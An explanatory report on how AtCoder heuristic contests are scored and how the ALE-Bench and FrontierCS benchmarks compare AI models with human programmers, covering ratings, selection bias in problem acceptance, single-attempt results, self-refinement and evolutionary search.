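AHC scores have no baseline, reference solution or common maximum, and most contests add up the raw scores. In the delivery problem from November 2021 (AHC006), a route of length T earned 10^8/(1000 + T) points, rounded to a whole number, and these points were added up over 100 inputs. A single invalid output reduced the whole total to zero.

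This formula gives more points for the same reduction in distance when the route is already short. Cutting a route from 10,000 units to 9,000 raises its score from 9,091 to 10,000. Cutting one from 5,000 to 4,000 saves the same distance but raises the score from 16,667 to 20,000, a gain almost four times as large.

Total scores from different contests can differ by a factor of a million or more. The DeepMind program for the fishing problem scored about half a million points. For AHC036, CLIST's *Standings RECRUIT Nihonbashi Half Marathon 2024 Summer(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 036)* (2024) lists about 1.6 trillion points for 22nd place and about 624 billion for 473rd. An average over both contests would depend almost entirely on AHC036.

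The same difficulty can arise within one contest. If some inputs produce far larger numbers than others, they dominate the total, and entrants have little reason to work on the rest. Some contests therefore use relative scores, which compare each entrant with the others on every input before adding up. Imajuku and colleagues list three versions:

- In AHC016, the program's result is divided by the highest result among all entrants.
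- In AHC017, where lower is better, the lowest result is divided by the program's own.
- In AHC025, only the program's rank on each input counts.

With the first two methods, the best program on an input earns 1 and the others earn a fraction of that. Every input then has the same maximum weight, but an entrant's total depends on who else takes part. In the following made-up contest, which has two inputs and uses the AHC016 method, a third program changes the order of the first two:

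| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total with A and B only | Total after C enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1.00 + 0.67 = 1.67 | 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 0.60 + 1.00 = 1.60 | 0.30 + 1.00 = 1.30 |
| C | 20 | 1 | – | 1.00 + 0.11 = 1.11 |

Program C comes last, but its excellent result on the first input halves A's points lead over B there, so B overtakes A. When ALE-Bench tests a model on one of these contests, it recalculates everyone's relative scores with the model included. A model that beats every person on an input gets a score of 1 for that input no matter how large its margin, but a larger margin lowers the people's scores.

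Neither kind of total can be averaged sensibly across contests, so ALE-Bench finds the rank the model's total would have earned in the original contest and converts that rank into AtCoder's performance number.

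## The human results used for comparison

ALE-Bench compares a model with the people who entered a particular contest, usually around 1,000. FrontierCS compares it with one program per problem, which an expert wrote or adapted. Both benchmarks call the result a human score, though a model could beat most of the contestants in ALE-Bench and still score well below the expert's program in FrontierCS.

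### From a rank to a performance

ALE-Bench converts a model's rank by looking up the performance that belonged to the same rank in the original contest. Ties in the original contest can leave gaps in the table of ranks, and Imajuku and colleagues fill them by linear interpolation. They describe the rule in words. Written as a formula, for a model at rank r between two listed ranks a and b with performances P(a) and P(b), it is:

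performance = P(a) + (r − a)/(b − a) × (P(b) − P(a))

If 40th place were worth 2,300 and 43rd place 2,270, for example, 41st place would be worth 2,290. Most conversions are simpler. ALE-Agent's program for AHC039, the fishing problem, had a total score that matched fifth place, which was worth 2,880. When the team submitted the same program to AtCoder's own judging system, its score again matched fifth place.

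AtCoder's calculation for people also takes account of the entrants' ratings, using a method similar to Elo. solved.ac's *Arena Rating System* gives a formula of this type for another site's contests. The performance of an entrant at rank k is the number X that satisfies:

Σ 1/(1 + 10^((X − Eᵢ)/400)) = k − 1 + 0.5t

Here Eᵢ is the strength of entrant i, and t is the number of entrants who share the rank. Each term on the left is the chance that entrant i beats somebody of strength X, so the sum is the number of people who should finish ahead of X. If 1,000 people entered and all had a strength of 1,200, the formula would give these results:

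| Rank | Performance |
|---|---|
| 500th | 1,200 |
| 100th | 1,583 |
| 10th | 2,007 |
| 1st | 2,520 |

Moving up 400 places from the middle of the field adds 383 points, while moving up the last nine places to the top adds 513. AtCoder's numbers differ but also rise steeply near the top. In AHC036, 473rd place was worth 1,310 and 22nd place was worth 2,516, according to CLIST.

The same rank can reflect a stronger performance in one contest than in another, because the number and strength of entrants vary. For example, competitiveprogramming.info lists one person with a performance of 642 for 824th place in AHC003 but only 180 for 604th place in AHC004.

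Performance has a ceiling in ALE-Bench, because a model that beats every participant receives the winner's performance regardless of its margin. Imajuku and colleagues point out that researchers could rank AI systems by their raw scores instead, which would show further progress. AtCoder adjusts performances below 400 to keep them positive, but ALE-Bench does not, so a very poor program can receive a negative performance.

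### What 1,200, 2,000 and 2,800 mean

AtCoder divides performances and ratings into coloured bands, which contestants use as shorthand for skill. Cyan begins at 1,200, yellow at 2,000 and red, the highest, at 2,800.

A performance of 1,200 is ordinary, since the human average in the ALE-Bench results is 1,260. The average contestant reaches 1,600 in about 24% of contests and 2,000 in 8.5%. Reaching 2,800 probably requires finishing in or near the top ten, judging by the performance values for fifth place in AHC039 and 22nd place in AHC036.

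These levels come from people who spend their free time on optimisation contests. The average AHC entrant is probably much better at these problems than the average professional programmer, who may never have written a simulated annealing program.

### Performance and rating

A performance measures a contestant's result in one contest, and a rating summarizes their record across contests. When AtCoder launched the AHC series in 2021, it announced that a poor result would not lower anyone's rating. Its official account, atcoder_official, explained in 2023 that the rating system emphasized a contestant's best performance rather than their average.

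The code that siman-man (2023), in *AHC rating calculation*, published for the formula of that time shows how this worked:

1. Each performance p produces a series of 100 values, p − 724.47 × ln j, for j from 1 to 100. A performance of 2,400 produces 2,400, then about 1,898, then 1,604, and so on.
2. The program puts the values from all contests into one list and sorts them from highest to lowest.
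3. The rating is a weighted average of the top 100 values, in which each value has about 83% of the weight of the one before it.

The ten highest values carry 85% of the weight. One excellent performance supplies several of them, so it can count for more than many mediocre ones. The formula gives the following ratings to two invented contestants:

| Contestant | Ten performances | Average performance | Rating |
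|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,500 every time | 1,500 | 1,417 |
| Uneven | 2,400 twice, 1,000 eight times | 1,280 | 1,782 |

The uneven contestant has a lower average but a rating 365 points higher. The two good results alone would have given a rating of 1,768, and the eight poor ones raised it slightly. In the real record from 2021, performances of 642 and 180 also raised the contestant's rating, from 784 to 819 and then to 820.

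Imajuku and colleagues explain that designing a rating this way discourages people from submitting only when they expect to do well and encourages them to try risky ideas that might produce an excellent result.

AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System* describes two changes made in 2025. Performances now count for less as they age. A short contest also counts half as much as a long one, because AtCoder planned twelve short contests and six long ones that year. The new system can still give a high rating to someone with an uneven record.

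A rating of 2,000 therefore doesn't mean that a person usually performs at 2,000. Imajuku and colleagues used AtCoder's internal data to compare ratings with results for people who had entered at least five contests:

| Rating | Contests entered, on average | Average performance | Results of 1,600 or more | Results of 2,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–899 | 8 | 897 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 1,200–1,299 | 11 | 1,168 | 10.6% | 0.4% |
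| 1,600–1,699 | 16 | 1,408 | 33.9% | 6.5% |
| 2,000–2,099 | 24 | 1,643 | 55.2% | 21.5% |
| 2,500–2,599 | 31 | 2,066 | 82.7% | 59.7% |

The same number corresponds to a higher rank as an average performance than as a rating. An average performance of 1,520 would put a contestant in the top 22%, while a rating of 1,532 would put them only in the top 38%. At around 1,880, an average performance would put them in the top 7% and a rating in the top 18%.

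This matters for models because their results can be very uneven. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, revising its programs for up to four hours, earned a rating in the top 11.8% of people but an average performance in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance score of 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings. Imajuku and colleagues conclude that ratings tend to overstate what AI systems can do, and they recommend using average performance instead. The research institute Epoch AI uses average performance by default in its chart of ALE-Bench results.

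The number of contests entered also affects the comparison. Under the older formula, a contestant who always performed at 1,500 would have a rating of 500 after one contest, 1,417 after ten and almost 1,500 after forty. A model that attempts all 40 problems avoids most of the penalty for entering few contests, while many people do not. The model also has more chances to produce an outstanding result.

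Average performance avoids both effects but is biased in favour of people instead. They can skip a contest when they are busy or dislike the problem, while a model in ALE-Bench has to attempt every problem. This raises the human average by an unknown amount.

### The programs behind the FrontierCS human score

In December 2025, Mang and colleagues listed "Human Experts" above the models on the algorithmic track, with a score of 95.41. This is the average score of the reference solutions, not the result of a group of people taking the test, so it has no sample size, no spread between stronger and weaker participants, and no equivalent of a second attempt.

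The reference solutions range from an improved version of a champion's program in the treasure problem to the simple all-in strategy in poker. None of the people who wrote them had to work under the limits set for the models.

The reference solution normally defines 100 points, so even a poor reference would score 100. If the developers had kept the champion's original program as the reference for the treasure problem, the human score would still have been 100, and the models' scores would have been higher. The human average is therefore a very poor measure of how good the human programs are.

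The reference solutions' average score of 95.41 is below 100 because the developers sometimes set full marks beyond the human result. Over 107 problems, the solutions lost about 491 points in total, including 46 for the poker strategy and about 5 for Square Packing. The other problems account for the remaining 440 or so. Mang and colleagues write that they also use known theoretical bounds to score some problems. Where such a bound defines full marks, even the best existing program may lose points.

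Version 1.0, from February 2026, gives a lower human score, 86.99. The benchmark had gained many problems, and the score may have dropped because their reference solutions were further from full marks. If the new figure covers the 172 algorithmic problems that the developers had listed in January, and the scores on the original 107 stayed the same, the reference solutions must have averaged about 73 on the 65 new ones. A model that scored the same on both versions would appear to have come more than eight points closer to human experts without improving.

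The research track has no human average. Mang and colleagues state that models are far behind experts on both tracks, but for research problems they support this only with individual examples. On several variants of the nearest-neighbour problem, experts who adjusted the settings of standard search indexes did much better than GPT-5 Thinking. On another problem, which required finding a simple formula to fit a set of data, an expert using specialised software found one with a complexity of 12, while GPT-5's had a complexity of 19. These examples show that experts can beat models on some research problems, but they don't measure the gap across all 49.

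### Problems that the expert had to win

Before the FrontierCS team accepts an algorithmic problem, a reviewer must confirm that the human reference is "significantly stronger than the best model's performance". This requirement selects for problems where humans lead. The published criteria for research problems do not include it.

Suppose the team has ten candidate problems and can score every program on a common scale. On five of them, the expert's program earns 80 points and the model's earns 50. On the other five, the scores are reversed. The expert and the model each win five problems, and both average 65 points.

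The reviewers apply the rule and reject the five problems that the model won. The expert won all five remaining problems, averaging 80 to the model's 50. A reader who saw only the finished benchmark would conclude that the expert was much better, although the two were level on the full set.

The team can also satisfy the rule by improving the reference solution. If the expert returned to three of the lost problems and raised each score from 50 to 95, the benchmark would have eight problems, again with a perfect human record. This could continue after publication, because the FrontierCS update policy lets the developers replace a reference solution when models catch up with it. A human lead that lasts through several versions may therefore reflect new work on the reference solutions.

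Luck can add to the effect. A model's programs vary between attempts, so a problem is more likely to pass the review if the model happens to do badly on it. On a fresh attempt, the model would probably do a little better on the accepted problems, even if it were no more capable.

Because the reviewers were supposed to leave out problems on which models won or came close, the 107 problems cannot show how often experts beat models on open-ended problems in general. For the same reason, the difference between 95.41 and the best model's 29.37 does not estimate the size of the general gap. The distortion depends on how many candidate problems the reviewers rejected because a model did too well, which cannot be determined from the published problems alone. If they had rejected 12, the reference would still have been clearly ahead on 107 of 119 candidates, or 90%. If they had rejected 107, the share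 would have been half.

The scores are still accurate under this rule. The expert programs were much better than the models' programs on these problems, and the problems show where models of that period were weak. Researchers can still compare one model with another, or a new model with an old one on the same version of the benchmark. But the rule may put the model that the reviewers used for comparison at a slight disadvantage, since the team would have removed some of the problems on which that model did best.

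Mang and colleagues designed FrontierCS to measure progress, and the rule makes sense for that purpose. Scores are capped, so once a model matches the reference, no later model can score higher. A reference far ahead of today's models leaves room for later ones to improve. The gap is a problem only when someone treats it as a neutral comparison of people and machines.

ALE-Bench's full set does not have this problem, because its developers chose contests by who had written them, not by how models had done. The lite set is a partial exception, since its problems were chosen partly for difficulty. Three models that Imajuku and colleagues scored on both sets averaged between 109 and 201 points less on the lite set. Performance depends on rank, so a problem that is equally hard for everyone shouldn't lower a model's performance. The lite set must therefore be harder for these models relative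 to the people who entered the same contests. The choice of problems can change the human comparison considerably, even without a rule about who has to win.

### The average entrant, the winner and the best known solution

Saying that a model is better or worse than "humans" requires comparing it with a particular human result. Three common choices in this field are the average entrant's result, the top entrant's result, and the best solution anyone has found.

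An early version of ALE-Agent competed live in AHC046 and finished 154th, with a performance of 1,915, far above the human average of 1,260. This result can accurately be described as better than most human contestants' or as well short of the winner's. The gap to the best known solution may be larger still, because entrants often improve on the winning score after a contest closes.

Comparing a model with the top entrant in each contest sets a higher standard than any one person meets, because different people win different contests. In AHC036, for example, a contestant rated 3,008, well inside AtCoder's highest band, finished 22nd.

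Suppose three contestants enter three contests, and each scores 100 in a different one and 60 in the other two. The winning scores average 100, but each contestant averages only 73. A model that scores 85 every time would lose all three contests but have the highest average. FrontierCS similarly compares one model with reference solutions by many experts. A single expert who had to write all 107 programs would probably score lower than the reference solutions' 95.41.

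The best known solution to a problem is found without a deadline and may combine the work of many people over many years. Beating it is a discovery, and a solution that falls slightly short may still be better than those of almost everyone who has tried the problem. Sometimes it cannot be beaten, as with the packing of ten squares. FrontierCS uses the best known solution for comparison in Square Packing, but only up to 100 squares.

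## What models scored with a single attempt

Gemini 3.0 Pro led both tracks of Mang and colleagues' FrontierCS leaderboard dated 29 January 2026. It had a single attempt at each problem, writing one program without running it or seeing any result. It averaged 33.12 points on the algorithmic problems, where the experts' reference solutions averaged 86.99, and 46.55 on the research problems.

In the 2026 version of their paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, Mang and colleagues still place the strongest models far behind human experts. Those models are now old, and the newest on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Thinking, came out in December 2025. Mang's *Towards LLM-Driven Open-ended Research* gives results for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, but they worked as agents and took dozens of steps per problem.

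### FrontierCS: one program and no tools

Mang and colleagues' first results, from December 2025, cover nine models on each track. Each model received the problem as text and had 20 minutes to return a program, which it could not revise. It had no code editor, Python environment or other tools. The team set GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to high reasoning effort, and limited Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20,000 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words).

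| Model | Algorithmic, January 2026 (172 problems) | Algorithmic, December 2025 (107) | Research, January 2026 (68) | Research, December 2025 (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 33.12 | 29.37 | 46.55 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 32.40 | – | 30.29 | – |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 24.83 | 12.65 | 21.51 | 14.65 |
| Grok 4 | 24.04 | 13.67 | 26.75 | 18.01 (Grok 4 Fast) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 23.10 | 10.87 | 30.91 | 23.74 |
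| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 20.64 | 11.80 | 32.12 | 28.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.34 | 12.53 | 21.66 | 21.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 14.95 | – | 29.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 6.91 | – | 13.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 5.84 | – | 24.65 |
| Reference solutions | 86.99 | 95.41 | – | – |

On the algorithmic problems in December, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about twice as much as any other model. Even counting only the best of its five programs for each problem, it averaged 52.06, well short of the reference solutions.

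Gemini 3.0 Pro's lead over the other models shrank when the developers added 65 problems to the original 107. If scores on the original problems stayed the same, Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged about 39 on the new ones, and the five other models tested both before and after the addition averaged between 33 and 45. Its big lead would then come entirely from the original problems.

This might be because the expert's program had to beat the best model's. Gemini 3.0 Pro came out just a month before the first results, so reviewers probably made most of their comparisons with earlier models and rejected problems that suited those models.

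The calculation may also be wrong. On the research track, it gives Gemini 3.0 Pro an average of 97 on the 19 new problems and GPT-5 Thinking 49. The 97 is hard to believe, so the developers may have changed the tests or the scoring as well.

In a separate test in February 2026, the Inspect Evals team gave GPT-5.1 a random selection of 43 algorithmic problems. The model averaged 7.6 points, with a standard error of 3.1, compared with 20.64 on the January leaderboard. The difference is more than four standard errors, so the selection of problems is unlikely to account for it.

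A difference in reasoning effort is a more likely cause. The published command doesn't set a reasoning effort for GPT-5.1, and the model finished all 43 problems in five and a half minutes, so it probably reasoned much less than in the tests by Mang and colleagues. The Inspect Evals team also found faults in its own set-up, including the guidance for interactive problems, and fixed them but didn't repeat the test.

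### ALE-Bench: a little below the average contestant

The ALE-Bench results date from June 2025, and the models had slightly more help. Imajuku and colleagues describe the test as one-shot, but they ran each program on the public inputs before the final scoring. If a program failed to compile, ran out of time or produced invalid output, the model was given the error and tried again, up to five programs in all. The attempts ended once a program worked, so the model could not go on to improve it.

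GPT-4o used roughly 2.2 responses per problem, o3 used 1.5 and o4-mini used 1.1, estimated by dividing each model's cost per problem by its cost per response.

The team tested 22 models in C++, Python and Rust. This table has some of the C++ results:

| Model | Average performance | Results of 400 or more | Results of 1,600 or more | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 1,044 | 97.5% | 5.0% | 1,456 |
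| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 872 | 82.5% | 5.0% | 1,422 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 860 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 1,328 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 92.5% | 0% | 1,194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 82.5% | 5.0% | 1,373 |
| GPT-4o | 585 | 75.0% | 0% | 936 |
| Human average | 1,260 | 95.7% | 23.8% | 1,414 |

o3's rating was slightly better than the average contestant's and put it in the top 43%, but its average performance was 216 points below the human average. About 70% of regular contestants had a higher average, judging by the percentiles that Imajuku and colleagues give for similar averages.

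The lower estimate is more believable. People rated between 1,000 and 1,099 have an average performance of 1,045 and reach 1,600 in 4% of their contests, almost exactly the same as o3. Attempting 40 contests raised o3's rating, whereas these people have entered about nine each.

Most of o3's results were mediocre, with a performance between 800 and 1,199 on 24 of the 40 problems. It reached 1,200 on nine problems and 1,600 on two. None of the 2,640 results across all models and languages reached 2,000, a level that the average contestant reaches in 8.5% of contests.

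Imajuku and colleagues ran each test only once and acknowledge that they would need more runs to measure the variation. Comparing scores across the three programming languages gives a rough idea of it. o3 averaged 1,044 in C++, 1,066 in Python and 1,063 in Rust, so its lead over the other models was probably real. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in C++ with an average of 872, but it averaged 613 in Python and 548 in Rust, where several models beat it.

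The comparison with people is also uneven, because contestants could test and improve their programs for hours or weeks. The extra time seems to have helped them against the best models. In C++, o3 averaged 1,116 in short contests and 946 in long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 938 and 688. But across all 22 models, the two averages were almost equal, at 664 and 672. Perhaps this is because many people in long contests submit one simple program and stop, and weak models compete mainly with them.

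Sakana AI has since changed what counts as a single attempt. In the version of its *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025) updated on 21 March 2026, the model responds 15 times and the program with the median score on 50 local inputs is selected. Sakana AI calls this "self-refine x1", which Imajuku and colleagues equate with zero-shot in their conference poster.

The median score depends less on luck than the score of a single response, but it hides failures. If six of a model's 15 programs crashed, the median program would still work, but a user who asked once would have a 40% chance of getting one that crashed.

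### Programs that work but score nothing

On FrontierCS, a working program that doesn't beat the baseline earns no points, so similar averages can hide very different numbers of zeros. These are the algorithmic results of five models in December 2025:

| Model | Problems with a score above zero | Average over all problems | Average over those above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 65% | 29 | 45 |
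| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 38% | 11 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 6 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 15% | 14 | 91 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 had almost the same overall average. Claude Opus 4.5 usually beat the baseline by a modest amount, while Grok 4 usually scored zero but nearly matched the expert on the few problems where it scored above zero. Some of the zeros may have come from programs that crashed or gave invalid output, or from requests that ran past the 20-minute limit, but the cause can't be determined from these percentages.

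Mang and colleagues found that most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working programs fell below the algorithmic baseline. The model did much better on the research track, where it scored 24.65 points, slightly ahead of GPT-5 Thinking. In the formula-fitting problems, for example, a program has to set up PySR, a package that searches for formulas, and check the candidates against the data. A program that does this correctly earns around 50 points even with little optimisation.

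Mang and colleagues connect this with the Claude models' strong results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. They suggest that a model tuned for software repair may still be poor at finding high-quality algorithms.

The reasoning budget is another possible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the two models with a budget of 20,000 tokens, had the two lowest algorithmic scores. Claude Opus 4.5, at high effort, came second, but it was also a newer model, so either difference could explain its higher score.

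Inspect Evals gave both models a single attempt at each of the same 43 algorithmic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11.9 and GPT-5.1 scored 7.6, which reverses their order from December, though the difference is within the margin of error. There is therefore little evidence of a weakness specific to the Claude models. The scoring could explain much of the difference between the tracks, because a basic working program gets about half marks on some research problems and no marks on many algorithmic ones.

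Getting a program to work is no longer much of an obstacle on ALE-Bench, and models now differ mainly in the quality of their valid programs. A Stanford database has results for 102 models on the benchmark by Imajuku and colleagues, including tests in which the models could revise their programs. The top 36 models each had an acceptance rate of at least 91%, where acceptance means only that the output was valid. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, from April 2025, had a rate of 98%, and Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model from June 2026, had 96%.

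### One added sentence in the packing problem

Mang and colleagues traced low scores in GPT-5 Thinking's attempts at the polyomino problem to a particular decision. The program must output a list with the position and orientation of every piece, and GPT-5 Thinking often used this list as its working record of the packing as well.

The list takes up little memory, but it makes the search slow and awkward, because the program has to work out which squares the earlier pieces cover to check whether a new piece fits. If the program also keeps a two-dimensional array with one entry for each square of the grid, it can check a five-square piece with only five lookups, however many pieces are already in place.

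With the original problem statement, about 30% of GPT-5's attempts were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70 points. GPT-5 then received an added instruction that began "Please use a 2D array to maintain the rectangle state" and told it to convert to the required format only at the end. The share of attempts scoring zero fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% scored between 80 and 85.

Mang says the score rose from about 40 points to about 80. If the program that filled 47% of the grid scored the 40 points, a score of 80 would mean filling roughly 74%, compared with the expert's 87%.

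Mang and colleagues conclude that models fail to identify which optimisations matter and get stuck on minor ones, such as saving memory. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could write a good search for this problem once it had a suitable data structure. Its low scores came from a poor early choice that it could not correct because it got no feedback from running its program.

It is unclear how common this is, because the researchers describe a recurring pattern but give numbers for only one model on one problem. They also did not compare their instruction with a vaguer one, such as advice to think carefully about data structures, which would have tested whether GPT-5 could find the better choice itself. A person who understood the problem made the most important design decision, so the 80 to 85 points are partly that person's work.

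The wording of the problem may also have contributed. The statement describes the output as a list of transformations, and a model with only one attempt may build its program around that format. In the 2026 version, Mang and colleagues report that models can be sensitive to small changes in how a problem is written. If so, a model's low score on one wording of a problem may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

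### More reasoning, lower scores

Mang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 Thinking would do better on the algorithmic problems if it reasoned for longer. They set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high and had it attempt each problem three times. The average score rose from low to medium effort, then fell from 15.3 at medium to 12.6 at high.

The main December results also used high effort, and in them GPT-5 averaged 12.03 over five attempts. This is close to the high-effort average over three attempts, so bad luck in those three probably does not explain the lower score. The medium-effort score has no second result to compare it with, and a difference of 2.7 points is small for a benchmark on which one problem can give 0 points or 100.

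Even if the fall was real, it may have come from the 20-minute limit rather than from GPT-5 having worse ideas when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning makes a model more likely to reach the limit, and a request that ended without a program would presumably have scored zero. The rule for accepting problems could also have put the high setting at a disadvantage, if the reviewers used that setting for comparison.

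Imajuku and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ALE-Bench with and without extended reasoning. With it, average performance rose from 833 to 860 in C++, from 782 to 883 in Python and from 767 to 931 in Rust. These are single runs, but scores rose in all three languages. Because the test compared some reasoning with none, its results are compatible with those of FrontierCS, where scores rose from low to medium effort but not from medium to high.

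In both versions of their paper, Mang and colleagues make the broader claim that increasing the reasoning budget does not by itself close the gap with experts. This holds for GPT-5 whether or not the fall at high effort was real, because even at medium effort, its best setting, it scored 80 points below the reference solutions. The experiment did not include Gemini 3.0 Pro, which scored almost twice as much as GPT-5 did at medium effort.

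## What test feedback, repeated attempts and search add

GPT-5's polyomino programs often did badly because the model chose a poor data structure early and had no chance to correct it. A contestant who had written the same program would have run it, seen how much of the grid was empty and tried something else. When people solve a problem by trial and revision, they often write the first program just to learn about the problem, but a single-attempt test scores only that program.

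Repeated attempts raise a model's score even without feedback. On the FrontierCS leaderboard of January 2026, GPT-5 Thinking averaged 22.58 points per attempt on the algorithmic problems, but 39.73 when only the best of five attempts at each problem counted. The model carried nothing over from one attempt to the next, so the whole gain came from variation between its programs and from using the scorer to pick the best one.

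### Self-refinement

A model can also build on its earlier attempts. In self-refinement, the harness runs the model's program on the public tests, sends back the result and asks for a better version, again and again. Imajuku and colleagues ran this loop on all 40 ALE-Bench problems in 2025, for four hours per problem, with programs in C++. Three of the four models they tested did as follows:

| Model | Average performance, single attempt | After four hours | Position among people | Cost per problem, single attempt | Cost per problem, four hours |
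|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | Top 22.3% | $0.04 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | Top 36.8% | $0.47 | $11.13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | Top 51.5% | $0.01 | $2.14 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without extended reasoning, came close to the human average of 1,260. It also scored well above o3, the best model in the single-attempt test, which had averaged 1,044 in C++ on that test.

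The single-attempt scores poorly predicted how each model would perform with feedback. o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro started nine points apart and finished 168 points apart. Speed may explain part of this, because a faster model can make more revisions in the same four hours. Dividing the cost per problem by the cost per response, for the ten problems of the lite set, gives roughly 150 responses per problem for o4-mini-high and 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

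o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 in short contests but only 1,307 in long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that models do well in short contests through sheer volume, since a person has time to explore only a few approaches, while people in long contests work out more sophisticated solutions. But the models also had far less time in the long contests. They stopped after four hours, whereas the original contests had stayed open for between 199 and 367 hours. In one run that Imajuku and colleagues plotted, on AHC041, o4-mini-high was still making large gains well into the session, and its program kept growing. They did not let any model go on for days, so the result says little about how models would use the time that people had.

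More tools did not help if the system stopped early. Imajuku and colleagues also tried OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness that could open the problem's visualiser in a web browser. On the lite set, it averaged 903 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1,198 for the plain loop, and 859 with o4-mini-high, compared with 1,411. The low costs suggest that OpenHands often stopped long before time ran out, after about 24 responses per problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In ordinary software work, a program that runs correctly is usually finished, but in a heuristic contest its score can still be improved.

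Budgets on the current ALE-Bench leaderboard are measured in responses instead of hours, which removes the advantage of a fast model. According to Imajuku and colleagues, there are five budgets, from one response (×1) to 16 (×16). Liang and colleagues quote the leaderboard's entries for AHC039, the fishing problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 543,052 at ×1, for $1.80, and 549,790 at ×16, for $47.50. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored 589,508 at ×16, for $59.60. The winning human program scored 566,997.

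Sixteen responses from Claude Opus 5 therefore cost about 26 times as much as one and improved its score by 1.2%. Its first program, which scored 543,052, would already have placed in the top ten, judging by the ranks in Google DeepMind's experiment on the same problem. There was still room to improve, since GPT-6 Astra's program scored 7% higher than Claude Opus 5's final result. Claude Opus 5 seems to have settled on an approach early and then refined it.

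### ALE-Agent: prior knowledge and branching

The plain loop can get stuck in this way because each version inherits the main decisions of the one before. ALE-Agent has two features meant to help.

The first is a set of instructions written by people who know these contests. They describe simulated annealing and beam search, how to design the changes a program tries and the function that evaluates them, and common tricks for making the search faster. The instructions give the standard methods from the start to a model that might otherwise have written a greedy program.

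ALE-Agent's second feature is a branching search over programs. It keeps its earlier candidates, picks the most promising one and has the model write several different revisions of it in parallel. It tests them all, adds them to the collection and picks again. This resembles the beam search that contestants use, except that the candidates are whole programs. A program with a mediocre score stays available, so the agent can return to it if revisions of the leading program stop raising the score. Working in parallel also saves time, because reasoning models are slow to respond.

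Imajuku and colleagues added the features one at a time and tested each version on the lite set:

| Version | Short contests | Long contests | All ten | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| With expert instructions | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| With instructions and branching | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100.33 |

The instructions raised the average by 97 points, with a large gain in short contests and a loss in long ones. With only five problems of each kind, one or two unusual results could have produced either change. But a loss in long contests would fit Sakana AI's observation that the finished agent did well where simulated annealing suited the problem and struggled where it did not. Instructions that emphasise standard methods may be a poor guide to a problem that needs an unusual one. Sakana AI also found that the agent sometimes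 failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its programs would run, and kept polishing parts of the code that hardly affected the score.

Branching appears to have added 615 points, but the costs imply that the branching version also used about 890 model responses per problem, compared with about 80 for the version without branching. Imajuku and colleagues did not run the version without branching for 890 responses, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from branching and how much came from eleven times as many tries. Sakana AI estimates that a person in a four-hour contest revises a program a dozen times at most.

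### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search takes the same idea further. The harness keeps a population of programs and repeats four steps:

1. It selects a parent program, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. It gives the parent to a language model, often with a few other programs for inspiration, and asks for a changed version.
3. It runs the new program and scores it.
4. It adds the new program to the population.

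Many systems divide the population into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, because the descendants of one early success could otherwise crowd out all the other programs.

OpenEvolve, a widely used open-source system of this kind, fixes its settings before the run, including how often it refines good programs and how often it explores new ideas. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a problem with this. When the task is to pack 26 circles into a square, OpenEvolve does not settle on a good answer unless somebody stops it after 100 steps and restarts it with different settings. The AdaEvolve system adjusts such settings during the run. For each island, it calculates a number G, a moving average of the squares of recent relative improvements, and explores with probability:

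0.1 + 0.6/(1 + √G)

If an island has stopped improving, G is close to zero and the probability of exploring is about 70%. It is about 65% when recent improvements are around 10%, and falls to 40% only when they are around 100%. Gains that large rarely happen after the first few steps, so the formula implies that the system spends about two-thirds of most runs exploring. This seems to conflict with the paper's description of a circle-packing run in which the later steps, with gains of well under 1%, were mostly refinement.

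AdaEvolve also chooses which island to work on next. If one island improves from 100 to 110 and another from 1 to 1.5, the second has the larger percentage gain, but its score is still far below the best. The system therefore divides both gains by 100, the best score on any island before the improvements, to get 0.10 and 0.005. It mostly works on islands where this value has recently been high, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

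When every island stalls, the system makes a separate call to a language model to examine the failed attempts and propose a different method. In the circle-packing run, the score reached 2.541 by step 7 and then stopped rising. At step 15, the system suggested a numerical optimiser for the circles' positions, and the next program scored 2.610. By step 65 the score was 2.636, slightly above the best human result of 2.634. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing these calls hurt performance most on both problems used for the comparison. In circle packing, the average score fell from 2.629 to 2.521.

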